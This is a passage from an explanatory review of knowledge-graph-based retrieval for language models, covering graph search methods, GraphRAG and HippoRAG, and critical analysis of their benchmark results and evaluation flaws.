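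When the model didn't follow the graph, it didn't always return to the answer it remembered. With slightly different answers and GCR, nano gave its original answer in 11% of cases and some other answer in 17%. The answer key was also unreliable. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers marked wrong by hand and found that 44 were valid.

The thesis compares these results with an earlier experiment on text documents, in which GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one from the document 31.3% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that graphs are more persuasive than text, because the models and questions were different and Dell'Oro explicitly prompted the models to follow the supplied information.

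Questions are harder when they require one fact from the prompt and another from memory. Suppose the prompt says that Mozart was born in Lisbon and asks for the country of his birth. The model has to combine this premise with its stored knowledge that Lisbon is in Portugal. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models ignored the new premise, which here would lead to the answer "Austria". Others relied too heavily on the prompt and failed to use their stored knowledge. Simple fine-tuning helped little and sometimes taught the models shortcuts or damaged their existing knowledge.

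Models can also give a wrong answer even when the right triple is in the prompt. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, as it answered 5,000 questions about films. Wrong answers were more common when the model's hidden states had little similarity to the relevant triples. The researchers interpret this as the model relying on what it learned in training instead of the triples, but the correlation was weak (0.15), and low similarity doesn't show where an answer came from.

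They also argue that models make mistakes by concentrating their attention on the few triples that directly link the question to the answer. Their results on this are mixed. Among answers with low similarity, 10.9% were wrong when attention was concentrated and 22.2% when it was spread out.

### Conflicts between a table, a graph and a text

Two sources in the same prompt can also contradict each other. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choice between them depends on their format. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, pairs of conflicting claims. Each claim came with evidence as text, a table, triples or an infobox (a list of key-value pairs like the one beside a Wikipedia article). To rule out answers from memory, they asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and kept only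 the questions it never answered correctly.

The models seldom pointed out the contradiction. They mentioned both claims in only 3% to 24% of answers when the formats differed, compared with 28% to 53% when both claims were in the same structured format. They also mentioned both much more often when both were in plain text than when the formats differed. So converting all the evidence to one format may make a model more likely to notice a conflict.

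When the models chose one source over the other, they generally preferred text and triples to tables and infoboxes. But the amount of information varied after conversion, and the models also preferred sources with more entries. When both sources had the same entries, the models chose a table over text 39.8% of the time, triples 33.6% and an infobox 23.5%. They still preferred text to all three, but tables now did better against text than triples did. Part of the apparent preference for triples may therefore have been a preference for more information.

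The models also chose a source less often when the researchers replaced some of its brackets, colons and separators with other characters, even though its facts were unchanged. A bug in the software that writes out a graph could therefore lead a model to reject correct facts.

These results complicate the common explanation that structure helps by drawing more of the model's attention. Dai and colleagues found that Vicuna paid more attention to an answer in triples than to one in prose, and suggested that this was why triples worked better. But in 82% of the one-sided answers that Liu and colleagues analysed, the model chose the source that had received less attention. When they forced three models to divide their attention equally, the models' preferences between formats hardly changed, though they mentioned both claims more often.

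## Searching a knowledge graph during reasoning

Answering "Who trained Ben's manager?" takes two triples, (Ana, manages, Ben) and (Dina, trained, Ana), and only the first contains Ben. Fetching every triple within two steps of Ben would find both, but in a large graph this can return thousands of triples. Researchers have therefore let the model direct the search while it works on the question. The model can explore the graph one step at a time, propose a whole path for a program to follow, or write a query for a database to run.

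### Exploring one step at a time

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, use beam search, which keeps only the few most promising paths at each step. The language model first picks out the entities named in the question. The search then runs as follows, with the part of the system responsible for each line on the right:

```
paths = the entities named in the question
repeat up to D times:
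    find every relation attached to the end of a path     database
    keep the N relations most relevant to the question    model
    find every entity those relations lead to             database
    keep the N most promising paths                       model
    if the paths contain enough to answer:                model
        answer from the question and the paths            model
        stop
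answer from memory                                        model
```

Here is the question about Ben's manager with N = 1:

1. Ben has two relations, "manages" (from Ana) and "shares office with" (to Carl). The model keeps "manages".
2. The database finds Ana at the other end.
3. The model judges that this isn't enough, because the path doesn't include Ana's trainer.
4. Ana's relations are "manages", which leads back to Ben, and "trained", which comes from Dina. The model keeps "trained", and the database finds Dina.
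5. The path now has both triples, so the model answers "Dina".

If the model had kept "shares office with" in the first round, the search would have moved to Carl and away from the answer. A larger N makes such mistakes less harmful but requires more calls to the model. The method needs up to 2ND + D + 1 calls, which is 22 with the paper's setting of three paths (N) and three rounds (D). A variant that picks entities at random instead of asking the model needs at most 13.

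The model can also fill gaps in the graph from memory. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the majority party in the country where Canberra is, but the graph has no "majority party" relation. The search goes from Canberra to Australia and finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The model can then supply Albanese's party from memory. This is useful, but it means a correct answer doesn't prove that the graph supplied it.

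Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 system, adds planning and self-correction. It splits the question into smaller goals, keeps a memory of the search and can revise a path that turns out to be wrong (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*).

### Proposing a path and matching it

In the second design, the model plans a path of relations before it sees any of the graph's facts. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is the child of Alice?" The model proposes the path "married to → father of". A program starts at Alice, follows every chain of triples that matches the path, and finds that Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie. The model then reads the chains and answers "Charlie".

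The only name in the plan is the starting point, so the plan still works after the facts change. If Ben gets a new manager, the same path leads to the new manager's trainer. But the plan fails if it uses relations that the graph doesn't have. For the question about Ben, "managed by → trained by" is a sensible path, but it matches nothing in a graph whose relations are "manages" and "trained". Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tune a model on questions with known answers, using the shortest paths from the entity in the question to the answer as examples of good plans.

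A short path to the right answer isn't always good reasoning, though. If Charlie is Bob's son from an earlier marriage, the path from Alice leads to her stepson. Training on shortest paths can't teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad if both kinds of path end at the right name.

### Writing a query for a database

The third design gives the whole search to a database. In Cypher, a query for Ben's manager's trainer could look like this:

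```
MATCH (trainer)-[:TRAINED]->(manager)-[:MANAGES]->({name: "Ben"})
RETURN trainer.name
```

The database finds every match and can also count or sort the results, so the model doesn't have to follow the relations itself. However, Luo and colleagues point out that a query with an error may not run, which leaves the model without an answer. A correct query also fails if the graph lacks one of the relations the query uses, as in the example about Canberra.

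In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this design on 139 maintenance tasks from an IBM benchmark, mostly about cooling machines in a data centre. As in their medical study, they used Samyama, a graph database from their own company, VaidhyaMegha. In IBM's setup, GPT-4 used software tools to read documents and tables, and completed about 65% of the tasks. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the same data into a graph of 12,647 nodes and had the model write Cypher queries, with one retry after an error. GPT-4 then passed 82% of the tasks, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed 83%.

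The graph mostly rearranged information that was already available, so any gain most likely came from the database doing the counting and joining. An ordinary relational database could do much of the same work, but the study did not include one. The study also changed the prompts and how the model accessed the data, so the graph is only one of several possible causes.

The size of the gain is also doubtful, because the 65% and the 82% come from different scoring methods. Under IBM's criteria, but with GPT-4o as the judge instead of IBM's choice of model, GPT-4 scored 0.665 for completing tasks and GPT-4.1 scored 0.708, against IBM's 0.65. The scoring behind the 82% also seems lenient. GPT-4o passed 21 of 23 forecasting tasks, although the researchers acknowledge that a Cypher query can't make a forecast. The paper also reports a 99% pass rate on the same 139 tasks, but this comes from rules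 that the researchers wrote by hand for those tasks, without a language model.

The pass rate depended heavily on how the prompt described the graph. The first version listed generic fields such as "properties" instead of the graph's actual property names, and the pass rate was only 55%, lower than IBM's result without a graph. Correcting this raised the pass rate on tasks about equipment failures from 30% to 93%.

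### Results on the standard question sets

Most studies of graph search use the same three question sets: WebQSP, the harder Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), and GrailQA. All three rely on Freebase, a public graph that is no longer updated. The usual score, Hits@1, is meant to be the share of questions for which a system's first answer is correct.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoG*, compare their system with earlier ones on all three sets:

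| System | Model | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought, no graph | GPT-3.5 | 38.8% | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Think-on-Graph (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Plan-on-Graph (2024) | GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| CoG (2026) | GPT-3.5 | 66.9% | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| Think-on-Graph (2023) | GPT-4 | 67.6% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph (2024) | GPT-4 | 75.0% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
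| CoG (2026) | GPT-4 | 77.8% | 89.7% | 86.4% |
| Reasoning on Graphs (2023) | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 85.7% | not reported |

With GPT-3.5, Think-on-Graph scored 14 to 41 points higher than chain-of-thought. The exact gain on CWQ is unclear because two tables in the original paper swap the scores of the full method and its less compute-intensive version (57.1% and 58.9%). Reasoning on Graphs nearly matched the best GPT-3.5 result on WebQSP with a much smaller model, but that model was trained on questions from the same dataset.

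CoG explores the graph step by step, but adds a library of "blueprints" and a way to recover from dead ends. The blueprints are sequences of relations taken from the correct queries for the training questions. For a new question, the system finds a similar training question and uses its blueprint, adapted if necessary, to help rank the relations at each step. When a search stalls, the model looks for the step that went wrong, goes back to it and reconsiders relations it had discarded. CoG also made fewer calls to the model, averaging 11.7 per question on CWQ, compared with 13.3 for Plan-on-Graph and 22.6 for Think-on-Graph.

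Liu and colleagues describe CoG as training-free because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but its blueprints come from the training questions. These blueprints account for nearly all of CoG's lead over Plan-on-Graph. Without them, CoG with GPT-3.5 scored 61.5% on CWQ, 82.2% on WebQSP and 76.4% on GrailQA, about the same as Plan-on-Graph or slightly worse. Better planning seems to have helped less than knowing which paths had answered similar questions.

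The models Liu and colleagues tested are also old for a 2026 paper: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, CoG beat Plan-on-Graph by 3 to 16 points. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) takes a newer approach, using reinforcement learning to train models to search graphs.

Small differences in the table aren't very reliable because the baseline scores come from the original papers, which don't all use the same scoring method. Zhou and colleagues found that the official code for Reasoning on Graphs marks a response correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, so "not Barack Obama" is marked correct when the answer is Barack Obama.

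### Wrong and outdated answers

A more basic problem is that many of the official answers in these question sets are wrong. *CBench* (2021) warned that such sets contain errors and go out of date as the graphs change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets by hand and judged only 57% of the answers correct on average. The figures were 52% for WebQSP, 49% for CWQ and 30% for GrailQA. The GrailQA sample had only 60 questions, so that figure could easily be off by ten points.

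Some answers don't fit the question, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are outdated, like the one that names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some lists of answers are incomplete, and some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with children.

CoG can score 89.7% on WebQSP even if only about half of the official answers are correct, partly because a system gets credit for matching one name on an incomplete list, and partly because Freebase and the official answers can share the same outdated facts. For example, a system that finds Humala in an old copy of Freebase gets the point, while a model that names Peru's current president from memory doesn't. Some of the reported advantage of graph search may therefore come from using the same outdated facts as the official answers.

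Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions based on a recent copy of Wikidata. GPT-4.1 wrote each question and a matching database query, and the researchers kept only those for which the query returned the expected answer. In a sample of 300, they judged 96% correct. GPT-4o-mini checked any answer that didn't match word for word, so that different wordings could count. These are the accuracy scores:

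| Model | No graph | With graph search | With the right triples supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 59.9% (Think-on-Graph), 60.2% (Plan-on-Graph) | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3% | 27.3% (Reasoning on Graphs) | 73.8% |

For GPT-4o, graph search added only about six points, while supplying the right triples added 31. The graph contained useful information, but the systems often failed to find it. The last column is a generous upper limit, because the model received only the few triples from which the question was made, whereas real searches also return irrelevant ones.

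### When the direct answer is missing

Real knowledge graphs are incomplete, and a good search should be able to work around missing facts. If a graph doesn't list Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, a system can still infer it from the facts that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and Jaxon is Jeremy's child.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, first tested this by deleting triples from the graph for WebQSP. They either deleted 20% of all triples at random or removed one triple from a shortest path between each question's entity and its answer. The scores show the average share of the correct answers that a response included:

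| System | Full graph | 20% deleted | One path broken | No graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

An incomplete graph was much better than none. But breaking one path hurt performance more than deleting a fifth of the graph, even though other paths to the answer often remained. In one example, the question was which country Justin Bieber was born in, and the researchers removed the triple giving his nationality as Canadian. The graph still showed that he was born in London, Ontario, and that this London is in Canada, but Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario".

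Some of the deletions may have left no way to work out the answer, in which case a lower score isn't a failure of reasoning. The team's later benchmark, BRINK, avoids this problem. It has five steps:

1. A program called AMIE3 looks for patterns in a graph, such as "if Z is X's parent and Y is Z's child, then Y is X's sibling".
2. The researchers pick cases where the graph contains both the premises and the conclusion.
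3. They delete the conclusion and keep the premises.
4. GPT-4 writes a question about the deleted triple.
5. Each system answers the question with the complete graph and again with the incomplete one.

The researchers also replaced the entities' names with random numbers so models couldn't answer from memory. They tested six systems on a small graph of invented families and on parts of Freebase and Wikidata. Reasoning on Graphs, G-Retriever and GNN-RAG used trained models, while Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT used GPT-3.5 without further training.

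Most systems did noticeably worse with the incomplete graphs. Under the lenient scoring common in earlier papers, Reasoning on Graphs fell from 69.5% to 63.0% and Plan-on-Graph from 57.6% to 45.3%. These figures understate the problem, because many questions have several correct answers and a system can score by finding one that wasn't deleted. For example, Generate-on-Graph, a seventh system tested separately, gave at least one correct answer to 60% of questions on the complete family graph and 58% on the incomplete one. But the share of those successes that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%.

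In about 70% of the failures, the system never found a path that supported the answer. In the rest, it found one but still answered wrongly. When the researchers supplied the right path and the rule for interpreting it, GPT-3.5 answered 84% to 88% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 90% to 94%. As in KGQAGen-10k, finding the right facts was harder for these systems than using them.

Some BRINK questions have answers that don't follow logically from the remaining facts, because the program accepted a pattern if its conclusion held in at least 30% of the cases where its premises did. For example, one question is what currency the budget of the film *Annie Hall* was in. The supporting path is that the film is from the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is measured in dollars. "Dollars" is a reasonable guess from these facts, but a cautious system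 might reasonably decline to answer.

Restoring the entities' names improved scores considerably, while the official Freebase codes helped no more than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on memorised facts. This is plausible, but names also show which entities are people, places or films, which alone could help a model choose the right path.

### Recall and retrieval

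Memorised facts can distort these comparisons because the question sets are old enough to appear in training data. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* by giving questions about films and sports from March 2024 to models whose training data ends at different dates. Without retrieval, Qwen2-72B, whose training data ends in June 2023, answered 24.4% of the film questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B, whose data ends in mid-2024, answered 43.9%. On sports facts that change quickly, the scores were 3.8% and 27.4%.

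Lin and colleagues argue that general ability can't explain the difference, because the newer model's rating on LMArena, where people compare models' answers, was only 6.7% higher. But the percentage difference between two such ratings means little. The 84-point gap implies that people would prefer the newer model's answer about 62% of the time, which is a real improvement. The sports result is more convincing evidence, because a model can't work out who won last week just by reasoning better.

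To separate retrieval from recall, the researchers created HybridRAG-Bench from research papers published after the models' cutoff dates. A program extracted a graph from the papers, and a language model wrote questions based on paths in the graph and the matching passages. There are between 863 and 1,040 questions each on AI, public policy and bioinformatics. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-72B:

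| Method | Source of facts | AI | Policy | Bioinformatics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought | None | 35.3% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary RAG | Text | 50.4% | 41.0% | 52.2% |
| Reasoning on Graphs | Graph | 37.9% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Plan-on-Graph | Graph | 43.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |
| Think-on-Graph | Graph | 44.5% | 37.3% | 44.7% |
| Think-on-Graph 2.0 | Graph and text | 58.6% | 59.1% | 60.4% |

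Think-on-Graph gained at most 9 points over chain-of-thought and lost nearly 2 on the policy questions, compared with double-digit gains on the older sets. Ordinary passage retrieval did better than all three systems that searched only the graph, even though the questions were based on paths in that graph. The best results came from using both passages and the graph. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) explains that Think-on-Graph 2.0 also retrieves text related to the entities it finds.

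The overall scores understate the benefit of searching because the benchmark includes counterfactual questions, such as how a result would change if a study had used another method. Chain-of-thought answered 83% to 92% of these correctly without any source, so they test something other than retrieval. Think-on-Graph scored only 14% on the counterfactual policy questions. Recalculating the averages without any counterfactual questions puts Think-on-Graph 11 to 17 points ahead of chain-of-thought, but still behind ordinary RAG.

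EvoReasoner, which also combines the graph with text, had the highest scores in the study, 69% to 76% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Lin and colleagues work in the same line of research as EvoReasoner and built the benchmark's graph with its companion program, EvoKG. This may have given EvoReasoner an advantage.

Lin and colleagues compared Think-on-Graph, using Qwen2.5-72B, with ordinary RAG on multi-hop questions in three fields. On difficult questions, whose paths run through entities with many connections, Think-on-Graph led by 10 points in AI, 2 in policy and 23 in bioinformatics. On regular multi-hop questions, ordinary RAG led by 2 to 6 points in all three fields. Lin and colleagues conclude that systems such as Think-on-Graph consistently beat ordinary RAG on multi-hop questions, but their results support this only for the difficult ones.

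## Building a graph from documents for retrieval

Most organisations have plenty of documents but no knowledge graph. GraphRAG systems build a graph from the documents in advance, then use it to find material for each question.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs less preparation than graph-based retrieval. It splits documents into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Because it scores each passage separately, it can miss a passage that matters only in combination with another.

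Suppose a company has three short memos:

1. Ana manages Ben.
2. Dina trained Ana.
3. Eve trained Carl.

The question is "Who trained Ben's manager?" Memo 1 is easy to find because it mentions Ben. Memos 2 and 3 each share only the word "trained" with the question, so they look equally relevant when read separately, but only memo 2 contains the answer. In a graph, Ana's node connects memo 2 to memo 1, while memo 3 has no connection to either.

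### From passages to a graph

Most systems work in roughly five steps:

1. A language model reads each passage and lists its entities and relations, usually as triples.
2. The system merges or links different names for the same entity.
3. It combines the triples from all passages into one graph.
4. When a question arrives, it finds the matching entities and retrieves their neighbours, the paths between them or summaries of whole regions of the graph.
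5. A language model answers from the retrieved triples, summaries or original passages.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If memo 2 calls Ana "A. Silva" and the system keeps two nodes for her, the path from Ben to Dina disappears. Lagnese and Gaur (2026), in *SelfGraphRAG*, acknowledge that their own system has this fault because it doesn't merge names across passages. Merging too many names creates false connections instead. If the company employs two people called Ana, a single node for both would wrongly link Ben's manager to the other Ana's trainer.

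### Community summaries and random walks

Microsoft's GraphRAG, introduced in 2024, groups closely connected entities into a hierarchy of communities, from small to broad, and a language model summarizes each one. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) describes its two search methods. Local search retrieves the entities that match the question, their relations and the summaries of small communities. Global search retrieves only the high-level summaries. It suits questions such as "What are the main themes of these memos?", where no single passage contains the answer.

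HippoRAG uses its graph to choose original passages instead. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, have a language model pick out the names in the question, which the system matches to nodes in the graph. If two names in the graph have similar embeddings, the system links them without merging them. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then scores every node by imagining a walker who starts at the question's entities. At each step, the walker either moves to a linked node or jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

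$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha) P^{\top} p$$

Here *p* contains the scores, *s* gives the starting nodes, *P* contains the probabilities of moving from each node to its neighbours, and *α* is the probability of jumping back, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5. In the memos, the walker starts at Ben. If links can be followed in both directions, the scores are 0.58 for Ben, 0.33 for Ana, 0.08 for Dina and zero for Eve and Carl. A passage's score is the sum of its entities' scores, so memo 1 gets 0.92, memo 2 gets 0.42 and memo 3 gets zero. Memo 2 therefore ranks second, although it doesn't mention Ben.

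The walker doesn't use the names of the relations, so a memo saying that Ana had lunch with Frank would score as high as the one saying that Dina trained Ana. The graph helps by connecting passages, but the model still has to read them to find out who trained whom.

In the original tests, HippoRAG used GPT-3.5 Turbo to build the graph. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its top five results contained an average of 89.1% of the necessary passages, compared with 68.2% for ColBERTv2, an embedding-based system. HippoRAG's lead was much smaller on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set (51.9% against 49.2%), and it did worse than ColBERTv2 on HotpotQA (77.7% against 79.3%). The researchers attribute the large gain on 2WikiMultihopQA partly to its entity-centred questions. Later systems show a similar pattern. *Democratizing GraphRAG* (2026) reports that a cheap graph method beat a simple combination of keyword and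 embedding search on 2WikiMultihopQA but lost to it on HotpotQA.

A graph's advantage also depends on how good the ordinary retrieval is. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier graph and summary methods, including HippoRAG, all did worse than the strongest embedding-based retrieval. The paper's new version, HippoRAG 2, adds the passages to the graph as nodes, compares the whole question with the triples and uses a language model to discard irrelevant triples. With Llama 3.3 70B, it beat ordinary RAG by an average of 7 points on multi-hop questions. In a November 2026 comparison, *EAGR* reports that HippoRAG 2's recall of the necessary passages was 14 points higher than that of embedding-based retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 5 points higher on MuSiQue and 2 on HotpotQA.

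### The same documents with and without a graph

Han and colleagues gave ordinary RAG and several graph methods the same documents. GPT-4o mini built the graphs and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions. Natural Questions consists mostly of single-hop questions that people typed into Google, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require joining facts. The scores are F1 for the first two sets and accuracy for the third:

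| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Ordinary RAG did best on the single-hop questions, but HippoRAG 2 beat it by about 3 points on both multi-hop sets. On NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, ordinary RAG beat Microsoft's local search on single-hop questions (68.7% to 63.4%), and the two scored about the same on multi-hop questions (47.3% and 47.0%).

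On MultiHop-RAG, the methods differ more on some types of question than in their overall scores. On questions about the timing of events, local search scored 50.6% and ordinary RAG 30.7%. But ordinary RAG did better on questions the documents can't answer, correctly saying so 96.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% for local search and 19.3% for global search. A broad summary may give a model enough related material to make up an answer.

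Retrieval from triples alone failed partly because the graphs were incomplete. Only about 66% of the answer entities appeared in the graphs for HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The search also missed many answers that the graphs did contain. It retrieved the answer for 39.2% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 88.6% for ordinary RAG.

On Natural Questions, local search retrieved text containing the answer only 42.2% of the time, yet its F1 score was almost as high as that of ordinary RAG, which retrieved the answer 86.7% of the time. The model could probably answer many of the questions without the retrieved text. In the tests of HippoRAG 2, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.9 on these questions with no retrieval.

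Some of the graph methods' advantage came from retrieving more text. On MultiHop-RAG, local search gave the model an average of 9,770 tokens, compared with 3,631 for ordinary RAG. With Llama 3.1 70B, local search scored 71.2% and ordinary RAG scored 65.8%. When Han and colleagues gave ordinary RAG about as many tokens as local search, its score rose to 71.0%. Local search still did better on questions about timing (49.1% against 43.7%).

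A better graph might restore the lead. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o mini, local search with Llama 3.1 70B reached 75.1%. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the better graph made almost no difference (68.7% against 69.0%).

### Summaries and unreliable judges

Global search is meant for broad summaries, which are harder to score than short answers. Researchers often ask a language model to choose the better of two summaries, but the choice can depend on which comes first. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged the local-search summary more comprehensive than the ordinary one in 97% of cases with the summaries in one order and 12% with the order reversed. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) compared two sets of answers from the same graph system. GPT-4o mini chose one set 90% of the time, apparently because its answers were longer and came first.

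When Han and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, GPT-5.4 judged the global-search summaries more comprehensive in only 3% and 8% of cases on two datasets, and more diverse in 57% and 54%. But most of the requests were about particular people or events, so this didn't test the broad questions Microsoft designed global search for.

### GraphRAG-Bench

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that the usual multi-hop questions test whether a system can find scattered facts more than whether it can reason about them. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has four levels of difficulty:

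- Fact retrieval asks for a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is.
- Complex reasoning requires joining facts from different parts of the documents.
- Contextual summary requires combining scattered details into one answer.
- Creative generation goes beyond the text, for example by retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

The documents are medical guidelines, which have a clear structure, and novels from before the 20th century, which don't. The benchmark measures each stage of the pipeline separately. It counts the graph's nodes and links and measures how densely they connect. For retrieval, it measures how much of the necessary evidence the system found and how relevant the retrieved text was. It scores the answers for accuracy, similarity to a reference answer and, on some tasks, coverage of the evidence and faithfulness to the retrieved text.

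These are the accuracy scores with GPT-4o mini. Ordinary RAG includes reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages:

| Task | Novels, ordinary RAG | Novels, HippoRAG 2 | Novels, Microsoft | Medicine, ordinary RAG | Medicine, HippoRAG 2 | Medicine, Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
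| Contextual summary | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative generation | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

At best, the graphs made little difference to fact retrieval. On the novels, HippoRAG 2 gained at least 10 points on each of the harder tasks. Xiang and colleagues included the medical guidelines because a graph should exploit their structure, but the gains there were smaller. Microsoft's system did worse than ordinary RAG on every task. A likely reason is that ordinary RAG left less room for improvement on the guidelines. For complex reasoning, it found 86% of the necessary evidence in them, compared with 64% in the novels. The graphs seem to have helped most where the evidence was hard to find, whether or not the documents had a clear structure.

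Finding more evidence didn't guarantee better answers. On complex reasoning questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG found 88% of the evidence but scored 38.5 for accuracy, lower than ordinary RAG. HippoRAG 2 found less (70%) but scored 53.4. Its retrieved text was much more relevant, so irrelevant material may have caused many of the original version's errors. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) similarly reports that for 73% to 84% of the questions a graph system got wrong, the retrieved text contained the right answer. Asking the model to break the question down as if writing a database query raised accuracy by 2 to 14 points.

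The graph measures are harder to interpret. Xiang and colleagues treat more nodes and links as signs of a better graph, and HippoRAG 2 produced by far the densest graph. But a system that fails to merge duplicate names also produces more nodes. The questions may also favour graph methods, because the researchers wrote them from entities and relations they had extracted from the documents.

### Agents that search repeatedly

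An agent can connect the three memos without a graph. It searches for Ben's manager, reads that Ana manages Ben, then searches for who trained Ana. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents make graphs unnecessary. It compared ordinary retrieval with five graph and summary methods, using Qwen2.5-7B. With a single search, the best graph method for each question set scored an average of 0.47 points higher than ordinary retrieval on general questions and 27.23 points higher on multi-hop ones.

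They then tried three kinds of agent. Search-o1 decides for itself when to search, while GraphSearch follows a fixed procedure that splits up the question and checks the evidence. The third kind learns to search through reinforcement learning. The paper gives the multi-hop gap with agents as 26.59 points, but this is the average for Search-o1 and GraphSearch, which behaved very differently. Recalculating the averages for each agent from the published scores gives:

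| System | General, ordinary | General, graph | Multi-hop, ordinary | Multi-hop, graph | Multi-hop gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single search | 45.8 | 46.3 | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 54.4 | 59.5 | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 48.6 | 49.7 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Search-o1 narrowed the gap between retrieval with and without a graph, but only because it made the graph results worse. GraphSearch improved both kinds of retrieval and widened the gap. Even the best agent without a graph scored 33.0, about 19 points lower than a single search with a graph (52.4).

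These gaps probably exaggerate the value of a graph, because the two methods searched different material. Ordinary retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the researchers built the graphs from the passages that come with each question. Those passages are a far smaller collection, and for the multi-hop sets they include the ones needed for the answer. On HotpotQA, the single-search gap was 27.7 points, compared with about 3 in Han and colleagues' test, which gave every method the same documents. The two tests also used different models and scoring, but a large part of the 27.7-point gap may have nothing to do with graphs.

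The scoring counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, which favours long responses. By F1, which penalises extra words, the single-search gap shrinks to 13.6 points on HotpotQA and 12.1 on MuSiQue. On two sets of general questions, the graph methods fall more than 11 points behind.

The original HippoRAG experiments allow a fairer comparison, because every method searched the same passages. They included IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching. These are the average shares of the necessary passages among the top five, over the three multi-hop sets:

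| Retrieval | Single search | Repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (ColBERTv2) | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| HippoRAG | 72.9% | 78.2% |

Repeated search without a graph closed about 60% of the gap to a single search with HippoRAG. It did better than that single search on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but remained far behind on 2WikiMultihopQA. When both methods searched repeatedly, HippoRAG still did better. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model might make better use of repeated searches.

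Fan and colleagues report that, with Search-o1, increasing the model's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters slightly reduced the average gap over four question sets, from 7.8 to 7.2 points. The gap shrank on HotpotQA but grew on MuSiQue, so the average for these two multi-hop sets hardly changed.

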